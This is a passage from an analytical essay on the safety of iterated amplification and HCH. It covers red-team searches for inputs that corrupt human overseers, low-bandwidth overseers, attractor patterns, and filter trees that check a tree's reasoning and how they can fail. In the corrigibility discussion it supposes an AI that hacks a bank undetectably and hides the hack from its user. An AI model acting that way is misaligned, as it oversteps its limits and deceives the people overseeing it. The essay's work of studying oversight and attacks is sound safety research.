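Christiano proposes to do this on a large scale. He imagines the person at a node as a thoughtful futurist or AI researcher whom others have briefed on every problem they can think of, and asks how many random queries we would have to draw to find one that was an attack on this person. Someone who produces a query every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, makes about 200,000 a year, so ten people make two million. He suspects that with a little deliberate selection they would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as by drawing at random. A year of their work would then equal between 20 million and two billion random draws, and he concludes that checking 100 million is easy.

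Christiano would be surprised if the search found an attack on a careful person. If it did, he suspects that designers could strengthen the person against it. Red teams, whose job is to attack a system before anyone else does, could run the search alongside the normal collection of training data. All of this rests on his intuition, including the 50-fold advantage that ten people would need to cover 100 million queries in a year.

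Such a test would be quite good at detecting widespread trouble far down the tree. Suppose that trees' top questions come from µ and that one in 100 of their questions at depth 6 is an attack. Then at least one in 6,400 draws from µ is also an attack, so 100 million draws should include more than 15,000. But the test could miss a lower failure rate that is still high enough to ruin a large tree. If only one in a million questions at depth 6 is an attack, the test might find one or two, and it has up to a one-in-five chance of finding none. A full tree with 16 subquestions per node has about 17 million questions at depth 6, so about 17 of them would be attacks.

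The test would catch some of Udell's classes of dangerous question more easily than others. Testers should come across a well-known ideological argument early, because people keep repeating it and its complexity is therefore low. They would almost certainly miss a string that only a computer search could find, since its complexity would be very high. Missing it matters mainly if an attacker plants the question from outside. An attacker who tries a billion wordings and keeps the most harmful can add up to 30 bits of complexity, which takes the question beyond what a test of 100 million draws would cover.

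The testers also have to draw their questions from µ itself. Nobody can invent a genuine depth-6 question in 30 seconds, because its wording depends on the splits above it and the replies received along the way. Drawing from µ takes only one split on average, so real sampling needn't take much work, but people would have to work through a real branch for each deep draw. If they make up deep questions instead, the sample will probably resemble ordinary questions, and the testers will learn least about the questions people have the least experience with.

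People split questions differently as the model improves, so designers would have to keep refreshing the sample. They could also use the sample to build the broad training set that Christiano and colleagues require.

### How much sharing the argument needs

Christiano says there is "no way" that his definition of complexity is the right one, but expects a better one is possible. He thinks an important ingredient is a way of splitting questions in which the graph linking subquestions to their parents is a small-set expander. Roughly, this means any small group of subquestions leads back to a much larger group of parents.

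Sharing that is high only on average would still leave parts of the tree with little of it. Questions about dates, prices and distances might have thousands of parents each, while a few specialised questions, perhaps on decision theory, lead mainly to one another. A branch that entered this small group could gain up to 5 bits at every level without much effect on the tree's average. If some subjects are more hazardous than others, as Udell suggests, such groups could matter out of proportion to their size. An expander has no small, closed groups of this kind.

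The sharing condition is also hard to meet. Suppose a million equally likely questions have 16 subquestions each, or 16 million in total. For every subquestion to have 32 parents, only 500,000 of them can be different. The number of different questions must therefore halve at each level, and after about 20 levels only one would be left. A working tree would stop earlier, at questions simple enough for people to answer directly. But if people copy the details of each parent into its subquestions, the number of different questions grows instead, by up to 16 times per level.

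In arithmetic, the stock can shrink a long way. Long multiplication reduces the product of two numbers of any length to additions and the hundred products of two single digits, which children learn by heart. It's harder to see how to reduce a question such as whether a consent form would mislead a frightened patient. We could split off "Is this sentence true?", which has many parents, but a form can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. To catch that, somebody has to consider the form and the patient together, and a question that contains both will have few parents. So some of the questions where human judgment matters most may fail the sharing condition.

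Christiano called the analysis important, invited others to take it up and expected to return to it himself, but it doesn't seem to have attracted much work. A commenter on his earlier post about making groups harder to attack later asked why people rarely discussed the approach any more, having found one passing reference to it in three years of posts on the forum LessWrong. The argument still needs a better definition of complexity and evidence of how often subquestions repeat when people split real questions.

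## The case for letting each person see only a small set of inputs

A designer who can't keep deep questions familiar can still limit how many different ones there are. If the person at a node can only receive messages from a fixed set of 100 million, someone can check how people respond to those messages before the tree runs, however odd they look. Christiano proposes this in *Universality and security amplification*, which also contains his complexity measure. The proposal doesn't require the messages to resemble ordinary questions, and he doesn't expect them to.

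### Interpreting a sentence without reading it

Meta-execution is Christiano's method for handling large tasks using only these small messages. Each person receives a short text with pointers to other messages, and either writes to further copies or replies.

Christiano sketched an example in the discussion under *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, a 2018 essay by Wei Dai. Dai had asked how people working this way would find the meaning of a sentence about "some of the undisciplined children in his class", who "couldn't sit still for more than a few seconds at a time". The table follows Christiano's outline, except for the last row, which is invented to show where somebody finally reads a word. Curly brackets mark pointers.

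| Person | Message they receive | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| First | What does the sentence with the words {X} mean? | Leaves {X} closed and has it cut in two in every possible way; one cut gives {a} and {b} |
| Second | What might the phrase {a} mean, and how likely is each meaning? | Cuts {a} again and returns a pointer to a list of meanings |
| Third | What might the phrase {b} mean, and how likely is each meaning? | Does the same with {b} |
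| Fourth | For each pair of meanings in {L}, what would the two phrases mean together, and how likely is that? | Sends out one question per pair and returns a pointer to a ranked list |
| Someone far below | What can the word "class" mean? | Reads one word and answers: a group of pupils, a lesson, a social rank |

The first person receives a pointer to the most likely meaning and passes it up the tree. They have organised the reading of a sentence about children without learning that it is about children. The answers are odd too, like the questions. In a similar example, Christiano wrote out one possible meaning of the six-word phrase "something you design for the present", which took more than 40 words and labels, with pointers nested inside pointers.

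### Two kinds of overseer

The person at a node is also called the overseer. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, the AI safety researcher William Saunders points out that discussions of amplification tend to confuse two very different kinds of overseer. A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day, can read as much of the input as time allows, and accepts any request in plain language. They mainly have to try to be helpful. A low-bandwidth overseer can receive only inputs from a finite set. This limit applies to both the original question and the replies to their subquestions.

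Saunders converts the 10⁸ inputs that Christiano felt safe with, and the 10³⁰ that he didn't, into lengths:

| Kind of input | 10⁸ possibilities | 10³⁰ possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
| Any lowercase letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| Greyscale pixels with 16 shades | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

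The first two rows differ so much because typical English is predictable. A ten-word input fits into the smaller set only if it is a common sort of sentence, and a surprising combination can be only two words long.

The limit is tighter still if the person remembers what they have read. Someone who reads a question and two replies, each drawn from 10⁸ possibilities, can end up in any of 10²⁴ situations. Keeping the total at 10⁸ would limit each message to about 460 possible values, roughly three words of typical English or two pixels. (This is arithmetic from Saunders's figures.) A fresh copy of the person could handle each step instead, with pointers in place of the history, but this breaks the work into even smaller fragments.

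Much of amplification's appeal comes from the high-bandwidth version, whose overseers use common sense, approach problems as people do, and could start work today. In the low-bandwidth version, as Saunders describes it, people first work out how to reason explicitly, and the AI system then learns from that reasoning. Christiano considered the low-bandwidth version the most likely to work, so Saunders warns against finding the high-bandwidth version plausible and then counting Christiano's optimism as further evidence for it. Working through the distinction made Saunders more nervous about the whole approach.

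### A person who could be a lookup table

If the set of inputs is finite, designers could show the person every input, record each response in a lookup table, and use the table in place of the person. Where the person's answers vary, the designers could ask several times and record how often each answer comes up. Saunders concludes that anyone who doubts that many copies of a lookup table could do a task should also doubt that a low-bandwidth overseer could do it.

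The lookup table illustrates the tradeoff. Fragments are unlike ordinary questions, so people's track record on ordinary questions doesn't show that they will judge fragments well. Safety depends instead on testing people on the whole set of fragments, which designers can do before anything relies on the answers.

This is a direct answer to the worry about drift. Let e(q) be the chance that the person goes wrong on input q, and let D(q) be the probability of q at some depth. The failure rate at that depth is

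Σ D(q) · e(q), summed over the set,

and this can't exceed the largest e(q) in the set. Drift changes how often each input comes up but can't add new inputs, so a limit that holds for every entry in the table also holds at every depth. Systematic errors should be the easiest to find, since one trial per input exposes them, provided that the tester can recognise the mistake.

The guarantee requires testers to cover the whole set. At Christiano's rate of about 200,000 queries a year, testing each of 10⁸ inputs once would take 500 person-years, which is a lot of work but possible. Testing 10³⁰ inputs would take 5 × 10²⁴ person-years. Christiano's red-team search takes less work because it doesn't go through every input, but it also proves less. If testers cover all but one in a million of 10⁸ inputs, they leave 100 untested, and one of those might be common at depth 6.

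Saunders adds that preparation can take as long as the designers like, even though each overseer works quickly. The designers could train people in AI safety, write a manual on how small questions can mislead, and have red teams look for inputs that cause mistakes. He considers this preparation safe because people do it under normal conditions. So the question is whether a community of AI researchers with plenty of time could train someone, helped by assistants, to notice an ambiguity in 15 minutes, rather than whether that person would notice it without that preparation.

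However, a table covers only the overseer. The model trained on the tree's output answers questions of any length, so nobody could tabulate its responses.

Dai wondered why the scheme would still need people, since people who can't use their native ability to understand others are "human transistors" carrying out an algorithm that programmers could write directly. Christiano replied that even people restricted to small inputs can express far more than hand-written code. He put more weight on amplification's potential to make a competitive system out of an algorithm that is far too slow to run. Dai pointed out that this advantage doesn't need a human overseer, and Christiano more or less agreed. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano uses "core" to mean a small set of questions and responses that can support arbitrarily sophisticated reasoning. He thinks that if amplification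 works well, the core is equally likely to be something people designed and understand or something messy learned from humans.

Nobody has such a core, and people may not be clever enough to write one. A commenter on Saunders's essay suggested having a tree of high-bandwidth overseers write it. Even if a tree of 10²⁰ nodes would almost certainly meet an attack, one of 10¹⁵ nodes might avoid attacks and still be large enough for the job. Another commenter objected that a corrupted tree could hide the harmful input inside the core it produced, and that input might then corrupt the people checking the core.

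### Skill that works only on whole sentences

Some abilities can't be used when a task is split into small pieces. Dai gives the example of a translator who has read a great many English phrases alongside their French versions. They may translate well without being able to say how, because they can only use what they have learned by looking at a sentence and translating it. This skill can't be used if no one is allowed to see the whole sentence.

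Christiano accepts the loss and proposes to keep splitting tasks. Translation gets worse, and after enough rounds the system may know no French and be able to do little more than suggest a dictionary. He calls a person who can respond only to the billion most common queries an "impoverished overseer". He hopes that many such overseers together could still become arbitrarily capable at reasoning and could learn to use outside help, such as human translators. Outside help has its own risks, but he thinks this approach may at least separate those risks from the problem of training the system.

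He also thought that people might rebuild much of the skill explicitly, by translating the source text into a representation of its meaning and then into the target language. Saunders gave an example of how an overseer could contribute. The overseer sees one word, with the rest of the sentence behind pointers, and sends out a separate question for each meaning the word could have. This still uses the overseer's knowledge of the word, although they don't know which meaning fits.

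Dai's sentence about the children shows how much work this could take. A practised reader might notice in seconds that it can mean either that certain undisciplined children couldn't sit still or that undisciplined children in the class generally couldn't. Christiano's outline quickly reached the first meaning, but he thought the tree would have to go much deeper to find the second, and he wasn't sure it could succeed without searching a very large database of examples or checking nearby meanings one by one.

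Recognising pictures looks harder still, since 10⁸ inputs allow only six pixels. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* includes Christiano's reply, which he based on three rounds of a game inspired by Geoffrey Irving's work on debate. Two debaters try to convince a judge of what an image shows. One says it is a cat because it has pointy ears, then supports this with a simpler claim, for example that two lines meeting at 60 degrees roughly separate the left ear from the background. If they end up disagreeing about a single pixel, the judge may look at that pixel. Christiano believed the honest debater could win quite easily, and that amplification could follow the same claims in reverse, from pixels up to "cat".

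Three informal rounds are weak evidence. The debaters also had an advantage over low-bandwidth overseers, because they could see the whole picture and so knew which claims were worth making. In a tree where nobody sees more than a few pixels, the overseers have to find those claims by combining what each of them sees.

A commenter also noted that the method works only for categories whose differences people can put into words. We can reliably tell apart photographs of two people who look alike, but often can't explain how. Debaters could agree about every pixel of such a photograph and still give the judge no way to decide whose face it is. A system could handle this loss of capability safely by refusing the task or asking someone, but a similar loss in the overseer's understanding of how to help people would be more serious.

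### Whether helpfulness survives fragmentation

A corrigible system remains open to correction. *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* describes corrigibility roughly as being helpful to the user and keeping the user in control. Dai suspects that our sense of corrigibility resembles a translator's skill. When he tries to be corrigible, he seems to build a picture of the user from everything he knows, use it to interpret the request, and balance the request against the user's values and, most importantly, the user's control. He can't observe much of this process. If it works only on whole requests from people in recognisable situations, someone who sees only a piece of the request can't use it.

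Dai expects the result to be an overseer who takes language too literally and doesn't notice. Many sentences are ambiguous in ways that only a competent speaker sees, so someone with a shallow grasp of the language won't think to ask which meaning the user intended. The system could later learn about helpfulness from people outside the tree, but the original problem would return. Learning from them in large pieces might corrupt them, and the system would then learn from the corrupted version, while learning in small pieces would miss what it needs. Dai saw no clear way for a system to learn corrigibility safely.

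Christiano replied that corrigibility, as he meant it, demands less than this. Dai imagined an AI system that is told to make some money and hacks into a bank undetectably because it doesn't know that the user objects to theft. Christiano called this a failure of competence, which a competent system would probably avoid. The system would be incorrigible if it hid the hack because it knew that the user would otherwise correct it. He thought such failures were easier to prevent than failures of understanding because they require the system to do something deliberate. Dai later added a note to his essay saying that he used "corrigibility" differently from Christiano.

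Part of the proposal still holds under the narrower definition. Christiano agreed that a small core couldn't reliably detect ambiguities. He hoped for a core that never works against the user's control, and that starts out poor at modelling people but improves as the tree grows. He still called Dai's essay a reasonable but not decisive objection.

Saunders described a trade-off in how much overseers see. Overseers who see a lot may be competent enough to predict what users would object to, but an attack may turn them against the user. Showing them very little may prevent this, but may also leave them too incompetent to keep the user in control. He didn't know whether any amount in between would make overseers both competent enough and safe enough from attack. A participant suggested testing this by having a malicious expert recommend deceptive actions to an agent in a simulated environment,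 while a tree of people without context tried to catch every one. Saunders thought the test would be interesting but said there were no plans to run it.

### Harmless steps that add up to harm

Christiano points out in *Universality and security amplification* that the group can still go wrong even if every entry in the table is fine. For example, someone asks "What does the user want?", receives a description of the user's values, and then asks what behaviour would be best according to those values. Each question sounds sensible, but together they produce a plan for pursuing an approximate description as hard as possible, even where the description is wrong and the user would want to correct it.

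In the discussion with Dai, he suggested different wording. Given a best guess {V} about the user's values, the person should ask what to do, so that the user can still be consulted when the guess is doubtful. Asking which behaviour is best according to {V} would treat the guess as final. Similarly, a person looking for the fastest way to make the user toast should ask for the method and its possible drawbacks together, so that the search doesn't settle on a method before anyone considers the drawbacks.

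These distinctions are easy to miss. Dai and Saunders both misread the original example, and Dai guessed that more than 80% of readers had too. Dai had assumed that a description of someone's values would include how uncertain the description was, so the second question looked harmless to him. Both men knew the subject well and could see the two questions side by side, whereas a low-bandwidth overseer might see only one of them, with {V} closed.

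Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the general point in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. He calls the arrangement a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment about a person who follows written rules for manipulating Chinese characters without understanding them. Searle concluded that following rules doesn't amount to understanding. Yudkowsky argues instead that the room as a whole may understand Chinese even if the person inside doesn't, in which case that person can't use the room to express their own taste in restaurant orders. In the same way, good people who carry out the steps of a computation they don't understand can't make the computation good.

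A computer processor likewise carries out a limited set of instructions that engineers test thoroughly, and the same instructions run both a spreadsheet and a virus. The limit on e(q) therefore protects against a person going wrong at a node, but not against a bad program made up of correct steps.

Christiano accepted that a group of well-meaning agents can carry out a harmful search for solutions. But he argued that harm arises only if something in the system selects for it, not merely because enough parts are combined. He hoped to start with agents that do no such selection and combine them without introducing any. To do this, the people at the nodes have to know which kinds of question introduce such selection. He admitted that being sensible isn't enough and that researchers don't yet understand the problem well enough to write the instructions.

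He also mentioned a less visible route, in which some habits and messages may spread through a large group better than others, and those that spread best could end up pursuing aims of their own. He thought the methods for protecting individuals might also work on groups, but found the question complicated and confusing.

### Mistakes in the splitting

An overseer may also split a question badly. Dai asked what happens if the person misunderstands a word, or if linguistics lacks some concept, such as implicature (what a speaker suggests without stating it). More copies of the person won't help, because they all have the same gap. If a faulty entry comes up at 1% of nodes, the mistake occurs about 195 times in a tree of 19,531 nodes. Someone would have to find the faulty entry first, but correcting it would then fix every occurrence at once.

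When an ordinary neural network gives a wrong answer, training adjusts each internal connection according to its share of the error. A tree of fixed overseers has no obvious equivalent. Saunders proposed a store of background knowledge that overseers consult and the tree updates after feedback. If a system breaks a vase because the store doesn't include the fact that vases are fragile, overseers in the tree would work out which missing fact would have changed the decision and add it. To find a fault, they would start from the corrected final answer and ask at each node how the replies should have differed.

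Dai doubted that they could do this. A programmer repairing translation software can see that an intermediate result makes no sense and trace the fault from there. Low-bandwidth overseers can't judge the result by their own feel for the language, because each of them sees only a small set of inputs. They might need an even larger tree to find the error in the first one.

Christiano planned to add the failure to a collection of past experience instead of repairing the tree in this way. He would trust the procedure that makes decisions from that collection, and aimed for fewer errors than a system trained by trial and error would make. The difficulty is then in the procedure, which has to find patterns in the collection that no overseer has thought of.

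### Why meta-execution is not enough

In 2016, Christiano first proposed meta-execution as a defence against attacks. He later added a note saying that the general approach still seemed plausible, but that it was now clear that meta-execution couldn't work on its own. He didn't give a reason in the note, but the most likely one comes from the discussion under *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, where he gave the example of a random circuit of 20 logic gates inside a black box. We can try inputs and observe outputs, but at some point we can only guess and check, even if we split the question into smaller ones, because there is nothing to reason about.

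Dai gave a more practical example, in which a learning system predicts some property of a molecule directly from past measurements. A tree that reasons explicitly might have to simulate the molecule's quantum mechanics, or even discover quantum mechanics first, and a model trained on the tree would have to learn those harder tasks too. Christiano replied that the tree could skip the physics and use whatever pattern the learning system uses, even if no one can identify why that pattern predicts well.

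The tree then needs a way to find such patterns and some assurance that using them is safe. Christiano called searching for trees that perform well "scary business", because it brings back the usual problems of machine learning. He thought some trial and error was unavoidable but wanted to minimize it. Because a pattern found this way isn't in the tested table, somebody would still have to argue that it is safe, and the overseers who might check that argument can read about ten words at a time.

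## The case that the dangerous questions look ordinary

In a large tree, a message may do harm just because people tend to pass it on. Christiano mentioned this possibility in discussing groups, and Charlie Steiner, who writes about AI alignment, based a different account of how HCH might fail on it. Steiner doubted that a bizarre input like Udell's mind-altering string would get far, because it would stop working once somebody reworded it. The patterns that last are the ones people repair as they pass them on, and he expected these to look like ordinary human nature taken to an extreme.

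He assumed a generous version of HCH, in which a perfectly simulated person has about two weeks for each question and can write at length. So the problem doesn't come from rushed work or poor imitation.

### How a pattern repairs itself

Steiner calls these patterns attractors, a term from the study of systems that change step by step. An attractor is a small set of messages where a person who receives one sends out another from the same set. His main example is very sad text. If a sad question makes its reader write sad subquestions, the sadness continues down the branch until the subquestions are simple enough to answer.

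Suppose someone considering eye surgery asks, "What could go wrong?" The next person asks about the worst complications. Someone further down words the question more neutrally, as "How do patients do afterwards, with or without complications?", but the mention of complications prompts the next person to ask which ones ruin lives.

A toy model with invented numbers shows the same thing. In the model, each question has an alarm rating from 0 to 10. People who receive a question rated above 5 halve its distance from 8, and people who receive one rated below 5 halve its distance from 2. After four levels, a question that starts at 5.2 reaches 7.8, and one that starts at 4.8 falls to 2.2. If somebody then rewrites the first question as a 6, it climbs back towards 8. Almost identical questions end up far apart, and small edits don't bring them together again.

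Answers travelling up the tree are harder to describe this way, because each also depends on the question, the other replies and the person's own thinking. Steiner therefore loosens the definition to a "probable attractor", a set of messages in which each message usually leads to another in the set. A pattern with a 90% chance of surviving each reader has a 53% chance of surviving six. If the chance per reader is 99%, the chance of surviving six is 94%.

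He guessed at four kinds:

- a way of framing the problem, which people keep using because it is how they first met it
- an argument that seems important to pass on, such as a case for working on something else
- a style or mood, such as the sad text
- a message that people share against their better judgment, such as a very funny joke or a seductive conspiracy theory

Only the last is clearly bad, but Steiner expected all of them to make answers worse, because a pattern can last by appealing to human weaknesses even if its reasoning is poor. Good reasoning might also reinforce itself, with careful answers encouraging more careful answers. But he saw no reason to expect a single pattern to contain all good reasoning whatever the original question was.

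### What changed Udell's mind

Steiner told Udell that adversarial examples were a somewhat misleading analogy for attractors. Removing every adversarial example is nearly impossible, but they probably won't turn up unless a powerful adversary looks for them. A change to the system is more likely to remove an attractor, but human nature leads to attractors even without an adversary.

Udell agreed. He had been thinking of flashing lights and their equivalents in text, but said the point about self-repair had significantly changed his view. He now thought adversarial examples would matter less, as long as nobody created an adversary inside the tree.

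This also makes his remedies look less complete. Banning computer searches doesn't stop a pattern that people produce themselves, and refusing to discuss politics helps only if the pattern is political. Of his three classes, ideological arguments are the best suited to spreading because believers can restate them in their own words.

### Selection among answers

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, raised a similar problem in his criticism of problem factorization, which means splitting a problem into parts for different people to solve. Wei Dai had objected that economists usually attribute the failings of organisations to their members' conflicting interests, which copies of one person wouldn't have. Dai asked why shared goals and unlimited free labour wouldn't be enough.

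Wentworth answered, in part, that selection can produce bad results even if everyone means well. Suppose someone deep in the tree ignores their task and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know X, followed by an argument. Readers who find the argument compelling will pass the message up the tree, whether or not the argument is correct. A huge tree produces many such messages and has limited space to pass them up, so those that reach the top may be ones that people are extremely likely to repeat.

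We can estimate when this would matter. Let g be the fraction of nodes at depth n that produce such a message, b the number of subquestions per node, and s the chance that a reader passes the message on. If there were always room for it, the expected number reaching the final answer would be

g · (b · s)ⁿ.

With five subquestions per node, the number of these messages expected to reach the final answer grows with depth if readers pass on more than one in five. Suppose one node in 1,000 at depth 6 produces such a message. If readers pass on half of them at each step, we'd expect about 0.24 to reach the final answer, and if they pass on 90%, about eight. In Christiano's ten-level tree, about 2,000 would come up from the bottom level alone, even if readers dropped half at each step. The person at the top reads only ten replies, so most of the 2,000 must also be dropped somewhere, and those that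 remain will tend to be the ones people find hardest to leave out.

Wentworth's urgent message should be fairly easy to stop, because someone who asked about dry eye would notice a reply that didn't mention it. Instructions to ignore irrelevant replies could reduce s to well below one in five. His other example is harder to stop. People reflexively leave out evidence against their own answers, and a claim without its counterevidence may spread further because it sounds more certain. This can happen while everyone is still doing their task, and the result looks like any other confident answer.

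Christiano considered a much more extreme case in *Universality and consequentialism within HCH* (2019). In Rohin Shah's summary for the Alignment Newsletter, the worry is that selection among messages passed between 10¹⁰⁰ humans should be much stronger than the evolutionary selection that produced us. No real tree would come close to that size. By Saunders's conversion, choosing the best of 10¹⁰⁰ messages is enough selection to determine about 127 words of typical English, while choosing the best of a billion is enough for about 11. A billion-node tree could still produce something persuasive, because the people in it improve the arguments they pass on as well as choosing among them.

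Steiner thought selection would be especially troublesome in philosophy. A person stuck in an unproductive way of thinking could ask the tree for arguments that might change their mind, but the tree may return the arguments that spread best. He concluded that HCH depends heavily on "philosophical luck".

### Persuasion in small steps

A 280-character limit on messages might not keep persuasion out, since, as a commenter told Udell, each message need only prompt the next question.

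Suppose a person asks how often eye surgery causes lasting dry eye. They get a figure and learn that it comes from clinics that sell the operation. A careful person would then ask whether clinics undercount complications. They learn that outside audits are rare, so they ask why regulators don't require them, and then who pays the regulators. A few exchanges later, they may have decided that published medical evidence is worthless and that patients' anecdotes are a better guide.

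Each of these questions is short, and people ask questions like them all the time. A good investigator might ask the same ones, and some of the suspicions could be correct. The person goes wrong by letting each answer change their mind too much, which doesn't show in the wording of any question. They also largely persuade themselves, since they choose what to ask next and may trust a conclusion more because they reached it on their own.

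The commenter agreed that changing someone's worldview in 280-character pieces would still be difficult, but thought it much less clearly implausible than Udell had suggested. It would be easiest if one person remembered the whole exchange. If a fresh copy handled each step, each copy could pass on the growing suspicion only through the wording of the next question, and some of it would probably be lost.

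### Reasons to doubt that patterns would last

Attractors need messages long enough to contain a pattern. A conspiracy theory won't fit into the ten-word messages of Christiano's low-bandwidth version, and people can't react to the mood of words that a pointer hides from them. A framing might still fit, because "What is the risk of surgery?" and "What is the benefit of surgery?" are equally short but lead the reader to consider different things. In his summary for the Alignment Newsletter, Shah wanted a more concrete example of how harmful optimisation could arise among people who see only inputs they handle safely.

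Steiner pointed out that we learn little from attractors if people approach them slowly compared with the depth of the tree, or if there is a vast number of tiny ones. In the toy model, people halved the remaining distance at each level. If they instead closed only a tenth of it each time, more than half of the original distance would remain after six levels.

A commenter objected more generally that if a reliable imitation of human researchers is bound to end up in a bad attractor, human researchers presumably are too, so the tree is no worse than the alternative. Steiner agreed that ordinary human thinking probably has attractors. But a tree contains copies of one person, who exchange far less information than a person remembers from one day to the next, and each copy has to produce an answer. He expected the lack of variety to make attractors larger, longer-lasting and weirder. The commenter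 suggested imitating a group of people instead, so that at least some readers of a bad argument wouldn't share the same weakness.

Steiner thought these problems had fairly obvious solutions for imitations of actual humans, but would be harder to solve in a trained approximation. A model rewarded for predicting people may learn to produce messages that make them easier to predict, for example by drawing them into an attractor. Training on a large share of answers from real people might prevent this, but it would be expensive.

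Wentworth expected copies of himself to watch for arguments that spread too easily, and was more optimistic if they could also run experiments. But he wasn't confident, because most people probably think an organisation of their own copies would avoid the usual failings, and most are probably wrong.

Nobody has shown such an attractor in a real amplification tree. Steiner called his list pure speculation and wondered whether there was any data on how easily emotions spread through a chain of messages. Jokes and conspiracy theories spread in ordinary life, but people there share what they like, and someone at a node has a specific question to answer. The analogy makes attractors plausible, but we can't use it to judge whether s would be nearer 10% or 90%.

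### What a filter for unusual wording would miss

Suppose designers screen for strangeness by rejecting the 1% of questions that least resemble ordinary ones, which is about 195 questions in a tree of 19,531 nodes. This filter might prevent most failures if strange questions cause most of them, but it would prevent only about 1% if failures have nothing to do with strangeness.

Attractors can still change the question distribution. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of ordinary questions have an alarmed tone, that an alarmed question produces alarmed subquestions 95% of the time, and that a calm one does so 10% of the time. By depth 6, about 45% of questions are alarmed. This counts as drift, since alarmed questions have become more than four times as common, and Steiner expected attractors to push people into somewhat unusual territory. But a filter that checks one question at a time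 would accept them all, because people ask alarmed questions every day. Designers would have to compare whole levels of the tree to notice the change.

They could also reword the original question slightly and run the tree again. Independent slips would make the answers vary between runs in no particular direction. An attractor might instead lead the two wordings to stable but conflicting answers, each apparently supported by thousands of nodes, as happened to the messages that started at 5.2 and 4.8.

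Christiano's own filter examines the reasoning. The Alignment Newsletter describes a second tree that reads a record of the first tree's work as untrusted material, looks for the best argument that something is wrong with it, and judges whether that argument succeeds. The second tree runs this check three times and takes a majority vote.

A vote among copies of one person doesn't help if the record contains an argument that person finds convincing. The copies may be better able to resist it if they treat the record as untrusted and look for objections. But the filter also depends on the assumption that any part of the tree that tries to corrupt the rest must contain the information about why its attempt could work, which a capable enough checker could then find. A sad tone or a shared framing may contain no such information, because it isn't an attempt to do anything.

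## What the questions in real decomposition trees look like

Most of the trees discussed so far are sketches or toy calculations, and whoever writes a sketch can make its deep questions as plain or odd as they like. A few groups have had people or models split real tasks. We can use their records to check, at least near the top of a tree, whether questions become simple and start to repeat, become strange, or turn into fragments that nobody can answer properly without context.

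### Trees that people built

The idea of asking a crowd to split a task is older than amplification. In *Collaboratively Crowdsourcing Workflows with Turkomatic*, Kulkarni, Can and Hartmann (2012) asked paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to divide jobs into smaller ones, which other workers could complete or divide again. In two evaluations, crowds that planned without supervision were only partly successful. Quality improved substantially when the person who wanted the work could change the subtasks. That person knew the purpose of the whole job, while a worker several splits down might not have known it.

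Ought ran its first group experiments in late 2018. Seven to ten people met online for an hour at a time, mostly to answer reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam (Ought 2018). Participants split the questions into subquestions, each of which opened in its own workspace, where the next person usually had 90 seconds to work on it. A question that takes one reader 5 to 10 minutes took a group at least one or two hours, so in seven sessions they finished only a few of the questions they tried. Ought then added "oracles", people with full background information and unlimited time, who directly answered the subquestions that seemed least likely to reveal whether splitting works.

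In March 2019 Ought turned to splitting up the evaluation of answers, partly because splitting any interesting task had required extremely large trees. It used a game in which a judge who hadn't read a text chose between two experts' answers about it. According to Ought's *What we do and why* (2019), one expert was honest and the other malicious, and the judge could read at most 650 characters. Judges could ask up to six questions, and each question started the same game again with a new judge.

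These trees also grew large. In the most extreme case, 22 people worked through 195 assignments and 42 subquestions over more than two months without answering the top-level question. Ought doesn't say how deep this tree went. If no judge asked more than six questions, it could have had anywhere from 2 to 42 levels of subquestions. To get trees to finish, Ought later had the two experts agree on one path to explore and give way to each other everywhere else.

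The most detailed record is in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020). An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert, wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, and broke the case for the claim into subclaims with supporting quotes. A second expert added quotes against each step. Each judge then saw only one step, either the main claim with its subclaims or one subclaim with its quotes. Ought analysed 49 of these trees, which had 207 steps in total.

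OpenAI built much larger trees in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), which trained a model to summarise whole novels. A fixed program cuts a book into about 200 passages, and the model summarises each one. The model then summarises batches of those summaries, and so on until one summary remains. A typical book takes roughly 220 steps, and nine-tenths of them are at the bottom of the tree.

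None of these projects counted everything we would want to know about the questions.

| Trees | Who split the task | Levels below the top | A question at the bottom | Questions that failed for lack of context | Repeated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions (Ought, 2018) | The participants | Not stated | Part of an exam question | Not reported | Not reported |
| Judging games (Ought, 2019) | The judges | Not stated | Which of these two answers is honest? | Not reported | Not reported |
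| Film-review claims (Ought, 2020) | Experts at Ought | At most 2 | "Given these quotes, how likely is the subclaim to be true?" | No direct count | Not counted, but two templates cover every step |
| Book summaries (Wu and colleagues, 2021) | A fixed program | Usually 3, rarely 4 or more | Summarise this passage | Examples only | Not counted, but every step makes the same request |

All of these trees are far smaller than the ones in the arguments. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces amplification with a person who has 100 assistants, each of whom has 100 more. The third level would have a million assistants, whereas a book tree has about 200 passages at that level. The ten-level tree Christiano discussed has about five million times as many nodes as a book tree.

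The trees that people split also provide little evidence about whether splitting ends naturally. The exam groups ran out of time, the largest judging tree was never finished, and Ought capped the claim trees at two levels. The book trees did reach pieces small enough to handle directly, but only because a program kept cutting until the pieces fitted.

### Context that a fragment leaves out

Missing context is the best-documented failure in these records. One false claim in Ought's trees was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The reviewer was describing immature adults, and the rest of the review makes this fairly clear, for instance by mentioning that one of them has graduated from college. But a judge who sees only the supporting quotes, which call the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats", could reasonably picture teenagers.

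Ought describes the pattern with probabilities. Let S be a false claim, q a short quote from the review, and t the whole review. For many claims,

P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1.

The quote makes the claim look likely, although the full text almost rules it out. The opposing expert could reply only with other quotes, and 200 characters were often too few to correct the impression. Sometimes 300 would have been enough, but in other cases the necessary information was spread across a review of perhaps 5,000 characters, and no short quote could have conveyed it.

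The claim and the quotes in this example use everyday words. The judge has no reason to think anything is missing, so they are unlikely to ask for more. The same was true of the rule-or-recommendation question in the eye-surgery branch.

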